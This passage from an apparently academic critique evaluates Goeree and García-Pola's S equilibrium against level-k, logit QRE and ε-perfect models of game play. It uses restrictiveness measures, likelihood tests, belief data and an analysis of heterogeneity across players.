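Area can be misleading because it ignores how far the excluded outcomes are from those a theory allows. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with two numbers between 0 and 1, such as the shares of people who choose A in two different games. One model allows every pair in which the second number is larger than the first. Another divides all possible pairs into a fine chequerboard and allows only the squares of one colour.

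Both models allow half of all pairs, so they have the same area. But in the second model, every pair is close to some allowed square on the chequerboard, so the model can approximately fit almost anything. The first model scores about 0.30 and the second about 0.02 on the measure of restrictiveness described in the first section, where 0 means a model can fit anything.

Area has the opposite problem for one-parameter models. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the predictions of such a model form a curve. A curve has no area, so the model appears as restrictive as possible however much behaviour it can approximate. Even the level-k region has an area of 0.00 in eight of the 13 games. In g10, for example, every level above 0 chooses R, so the region is a line from the centre of the choice triangle to one corner.

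Restrictiveness avoids both problems because it measures the average distance between the model and artificial data. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated it for three models, using the 466 games from the first section. The artificial data could be anything that satisfied a mild rule about actions that are always best or always worse than another action. Both measures in the table use random play as the naive guess.

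| | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 44 |
| Level-1 with logit noise | 1 | 0.970 | 73 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy with logit noise | 2 | 0.971 | 73 |

All three models fit artificial data hardly better than random play does, so their success with real data isn't due to flexibility. This limits Goeree and García-Pola's complaint about level-k and QRE. The two models can fit a wide range of results if a researcher chooses a new mix of levels or a new λ for every game, but not if the parameters stay the same across games, because parameters that suit one game will usually be wrong for the next.

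The areas in Goeree and García-Pola's comparison are calculated for one game at a time, so they don't measure how much a model rules out when its parameters must be the same in every game. S equilibrium, for example, rules out much more if ε is the same in every game. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* extends restrictiveness from models to fitting procedures, so it could give different scores to choosing ε once and choosing it separately for each game.

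The table also shows that adding logit noise to the cognitive hierarchy model raises its completeness from 44 to 73 per cent and hardly reduces its restrictiveness. Goeree and García-Pola compared S equilibrium with a version of level-k in which only level-0 players make errors, so they left out the improvement that helps this family of models most.

### Sets against curves

Goeree and García-Pola also compared the theories by how likely they make the observed choices. They calculated

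G = 2 ln(Lₘₐₓ / L),

where L is the likelihood of the choices under the model and Lₘₐₓ is the highest likelihood that any prediction could achieve. G is 0 if the model matches the average choices in each session exactly, and it rises as the fit gets worse. They rejected a model in a game if G was above the threshold for significance at the 1 per cent level.

The researchers compared S equilibrium with logit QRE and a level-k model with Poisson-distributed levels, each of which has one parameter. They also included two models based on earlier theories of mistakes. In the ε-perfect model, people choose the best, second-best and worst of three actions in the proportions 1 : ε : ε. In the ε-proper model, the proportions are 1 : ε : ε², as in µ equilibrium.

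| | Games in which the test rejected the model (of 13) | Better than logit QRE out of sample (% of comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium | 0 | 99.9 |
| ε-perfect | 5 | 97.1 |
| ε-proper | 4 | 84.7 |
| Logit QRE | 9 | – |
| Poisson level-k | 7 | 31.6 |

The G for S equilibrium was 0.00 in ten of the 13 games. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a set fits perfectly whenever it contains the session averages, while a curve has to pass exactly through them.

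In g8, people chose Y 76 per cent of the time and R, the next most common action, 18 per cent. The estimated ε was 0.23, approximately the ratio of R's frequency to Y's. In games with a single session, the estimate is generally just large enough for the set to reach the average. For these games, the test mainly checks whether the most common action was a best reply to how the group played. In all but one session it was, or came close enough for the test not to reject it. This regularity is real, but it is much less informative than a prediction of how often people choose each action.

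The tests on new games have the same weakness. The researchers estimated each model's parameter on some of the games, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this for every combination of games. Raising ε only enlarges the sets S equilibrium predicts, so it never worsens the fit. The estimated ε in g3 is 1, so any combination that includes g3 must also give an ε of 1. At that value, S equilibrium requires only that the most common action be a best reply, and the test doesn't penalise it for predicting so little. The 16,368 comparisons also reuse the same 13 games, so they are far from independent.

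The best reply to this objection is that a model with a fixed parameter is also tested as a set, because a statistical test accepts a range of results around any curve, as described in the previous section. Goeree and García-Pola also compare the ε-perfect model with logit QRE and Poisson level-k. All three are curves with one parameter, so the ε-perfect model has no advantage from being a set. It did better than logit QRE in 97 per cent of the comparisons on new games and better than level-k in 98 per cent.

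This is good evidence that, in these games, people's mistakes depended less on payoff differences than logit QRE assumes. The ε-perfect model treats a slightly worse action and a much worse one alike. In g2, its misfit was 1.23 times the threshold for rejection, compared with 23 times for logit QRE. But the researchers chose several of the games to expose weaknesses in QRE and level-k, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to more ordinary games.

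The parameter ε is supposed to reflect a game's complexity, meaning how hard it is to find the best reply. The estimates vary widely, from 0.06 in g4 to 1 in g3, where each action is the best reply to a third of all beliefs. But Goeree and García-Pola inferred the complexity from the choices it is meant to explain. A researcher could instead set ε before anyone plays, with an index like Zhu and colleagues', which predicts from the payoffs alone how noisy choices will be.

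### What people believed

The belief data allow a test that doesn't depend on how well the theories fit choices. In all 13 games, the average belief differed significantly from the average choice, which contradicts QRE's assumption that beliefs are correct. In every game, people underestimated how often others would choose the most common action. In g4, for instance, people chose B 91 per cent of the time but on average expected others to choose it 56 per cent of the time. They seem to have thought that other people's choices were noisier than they were, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' estimates from a much larger set of games.

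Only 3.7 per cent of the stated beliefs were level-k beliefs. This counts against the simplest version of the model, but the test is demanding. A level-1 player should believe that all actions are equally likely, and in these games a player at a higher level should usually be certain of one action. Someone who set the sliders to 90, 5 and 5 per cent would be close to a level-2 belief but would not match it. Hyndman and colleagues allowed for errors in reported beliefs and found that a minority of people held beliefs close to those of level-1 players.

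People chose the best reply to their stated belief 63.8 per cent of the time, the second-best reply 25.6 per cent and the worst 10.6 per cent. This is compatible with people responding to payoffs with errors. It also means that more than a third of choices would need another explanation even if everyone correctly identified the best action.

Goeree and García-Pola report that 78 per cent of individual beliefs were consequentially unbiased, meaning that the best action given the belief was also the best action given the group's actual choices. Weighting the rates for the 13 games by the number of observations gives 84 per cent. The same weighting reproduces the paper's other pooled figures, so the 78 per cent must either come from a different calculation or be an error.

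Either figure should be compared with chance. In g3, each action is the best reply to a third of all possible beliefs, so random beliefs would be right a third of the time. People were right 59 per cent of the time, which is clearly better than chance but far from general agreement. In games where one action is the best reply to most beliefs, a high rate is much weaker evidence.

In g2, the reported rate of 100 per cent is uninformative because no belief could have counted as wrong. B is better than Y in this game if people choose R more often than Y, and in the experiment they chose each 6 per cent of the time, so B and Y were equally good replies to actual play. B also never pays less than R, so every belief makes B or Y a best reply. People chose B 88 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of all choices were best replies to the stated beliefs. In at least a third of all choices, therefore,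 people chose B although their own stated belief made Y better.

### Does S equilibrium explain heterogeneity?

Goeree and García-Pola write that S equilibrium "naturally accommodates within-subject and across-subject heterogeneity". Its choice sets can include the choices of sophisticated people who never make mistakes and of less sophisticated people who sometimes do. The theory also doesn't assume that a person's level stays the same from one game to the next, an assumption that the experiments contradict.

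Suppose that 100 people play a game with three actions, and on average they choose the best action 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 12.5 per cent. Because 12.5 is one sixth of 75, these averages lie on the boundary of what S equilibrium allows with ε = 1/6. They could arise because 25 people always choose a wrong action and the other 75 never do, or because everyone makes a mistake a quarter of the time.

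Now suppose the same people play a second game and the averages are the same. The table gives the expected numbers of people.

| | Best action in both games | Best action in one game | Best action in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 25 people make mistakes in both games | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Everyone makes mistakes a quarter of the time | 56 | 38 | 6 |
| A different 25 people make mistakes in the second game | 50 | 50 | 0 |

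If Ann made a mistake in the first game, the chance that she makes one in the second is 100, 25 or 0 per cent, depending on the population. S equilibrium is compatible with all three and does not predict which one holds. It is also compatible with any number of people between 50 and 75 choosing the best action twice. Letting ε differ between the games would loosen even the limits on the averages.

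We could also read the theory as a restriction on each person's own frequencies, which fits better with the description of people who never or only occasionally make mistakes. With ε = 1/6, everyone would then have to choose the best action at least 75 per cent of the time, which rules out a population in which 25 people are always wrong. But this reading still doesn't link Ann's mistakes in one game to her mistakes in another, and the pooled hit rate suggests that 42 per cent of people were outside the sets.

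Those people's choices do not necessarily refute it, because 15 rounds are too few to measure a person's frequencies precisely. Someone who makes mistakes exactly a quarter of the time, divided evenly between the two worse actions, would have frequencies inside the set in only about 40 per cent of such experiments. The existing data could also help distinguish between everyone making mistakes equally often and a quarter of people always being wrong. In a game with only one choice set, about 40 per cent of people should be inside it in the first case and about 75 per cent in the second. The likelihood tests can't detect this difference because they use only session averages.

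We can learn even less from the experiment about how a person's choices change between games. Goeree and García-Pola report 2,163 choices, which is exactly the number we would get if 133 people each played one game for 15 rounds and eight people each played three games for seven rounds per game. Almost everyone therefore probably played only one game, although the instructions mention a series of games. The paper does not compare any person's choices across games. Changes within a game may reflect learning, because people saw results after every round.

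The ε-perfect model did well in the fairest comparison, but it gives everyone in a symmetric equilibrium the same choice probabilities. It therefore allows no more lasting differences between people than QRE with a common λ does.

To predict differences between people, S equilibrium would need a distribution over its choice set that specifies how many people make mistakes and how often. In a study of how people value lotteries, Einsiedler shows how to score such a distribution. Each theory of risk has a parameter distribution fixed in advance and is scored on how closely its predicted spread of answers matches the actual spread. Two of the three theories could not produce the observed spread. S equilibrium can't fail such a test because it doesn't predict a particular spread.

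For individuals, Einsiedler describes a stricter test. A researcher starts with the distribution for the whole population, updates it with a person's earlier answers and predicts their next one. This prediction must be more accurate than one based on the population distribution alone. In the first population in the table, one mistake by Ann raises the predicted chance of another from 25 to 100 per cent. In the second, the chance stays at 25 per cent, so her history does not improve the prediction.
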